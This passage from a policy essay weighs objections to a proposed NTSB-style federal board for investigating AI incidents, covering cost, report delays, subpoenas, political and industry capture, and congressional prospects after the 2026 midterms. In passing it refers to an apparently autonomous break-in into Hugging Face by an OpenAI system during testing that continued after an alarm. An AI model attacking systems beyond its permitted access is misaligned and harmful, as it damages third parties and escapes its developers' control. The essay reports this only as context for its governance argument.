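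The cost would be modest, about a fifth of what the Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI each year. The NTSB spends roughly $350,000 a year for each employee, so an AI board with 50 staff might cost about $17 million. Ten investigations that used AI models as heavily as Wijk and colleagues did would add about $4 million. This estimate is rough because AI specialists can earn far more in industry than the government usually pays, and the board would need special permission to compete for them. Without that permission, it could end up filling only 20 of 50 funded positions.

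Slowness is a more serious worry. Developers replace their models quickly, so a report that appears a year after an incident may describe a system nobody uses any more. Findings about how a particular model reasons go out of date quickly, but findings about how a company is managed stay useful for longer, because a company that lets tests continue after an alarm will probably do the same with its next model. A board could publish the technical facts within weeks and take longer over managers' decisions, roughly as the NTSB separates its factual reports from its findings of probable cause.

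A board with subpoena power could make the most cooperative companies less open than they are now. OpenAI opened its records to METR and Redwood voluntarily, but it might have given an agency with that power only what its lawyers could not refuse. This risk has to be weighed against the benefit of getting information from companies that would otherwise say nothing. At the 2024 Senate hearing, Trey Herr argued that subpoenas are useful where a company has a profit motive for protecting information, according to The Washington Times (2024), and a frontier developer preparing to sell a new model has such a motive. Cooperative companies would have little reason to become less open if a board asked for information before issuing subpoenas and protected what engineers told it.

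Of the objections to Markey's board, political capture has the least satisfactory answer. The President could appoint loyal members, dismiss any who caused trouble, or leave seats empty. Supporters can point out that the alternatives are at least as exposed, since the President also controls DHS, the Commerce Department and the White House force, and can dismiss the FTC's commissioners. The risk of capture is therefore a poor reason to prefer an existing agency.

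The risk that a President captures the board might still be a reason to prefer no board at all. People expect a White House task force to reflect the President's wishes, but they might trust a captured board because it looked independent. The NTSB's limit on members from one party helps a little, since a minority member can publicly dissent. Publishing its reasons for declining cases would help more, because outsiders could see whether the President's favourite companies kept escaping investigation.

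Industry could capture a board as well. The Washington Times noted in its account of the 2024 hearing that cyber security specialists move between government and companies throughout their careers, and that the government is a client of the leading firms. The same is increasingly true of AI. Full-time membership would prevent members from holding a second job, but they could still hope for a well-paid one at a frontier developer afterwards. Banning them from working for investigated companies for a year or two after leaving the board would reduce the temptation but make recruitment harder.

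None of these objections justifies leaving investigations to companies and the outsiders they invite. Duplication, cost and slowness can be addressed through design. Lack of candour and regulatory capture are harder to prevent, and a badly drafted statute could make both worse.

### Congress after the November elections

The House Oversight subcommittee on cyber security, information technology and government innovation held a hearing on AI and cyber incidents on 2 December, a month after the midterm elections. Members agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats signalled plans to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*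 (White, 2026) reports that subcommittee members indicated that current law might be enough.

The Republicans have a point about unused powers, such as the FTC's authority to issue subpoenas and order studies. But existing law is poorly suited to autonomous attacks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally requires someone to have gained access intentionally or knowingly. Prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Even a successful prosecution would focus on one defendant's guilt, and other developers would learn only what came out at trial.

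Members of both parties have some interest in legislation. Seven of the 26 House members who founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November are Republicans. Moran co-chairs it with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Smalley called the number of Republicans notable because the White House has steadfastly opposed regulating AI. The caucus plans to push bipartisan bills, including on how to respond quickly to AI security incidents.

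In September, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. According to the Semafor report that LaCasse cites, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of their motivation. Cruz and Thune can do more for a bill than most sponsors because Cruz's committee oversees NIST and Thune decides what reaches the Senate floor.

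The bills already introduced will lapse if they do not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A member would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, and they would have to go through committee from the beginning. President Trump would also have to sign any bill that passed, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. The administration has argued that heavy restrictions on AI could make the United States less competitive. A board that cannot order a company to do anything is easier to reconcile with that position than a licensing system or a kill switch, which may be its supporters' best political argument.
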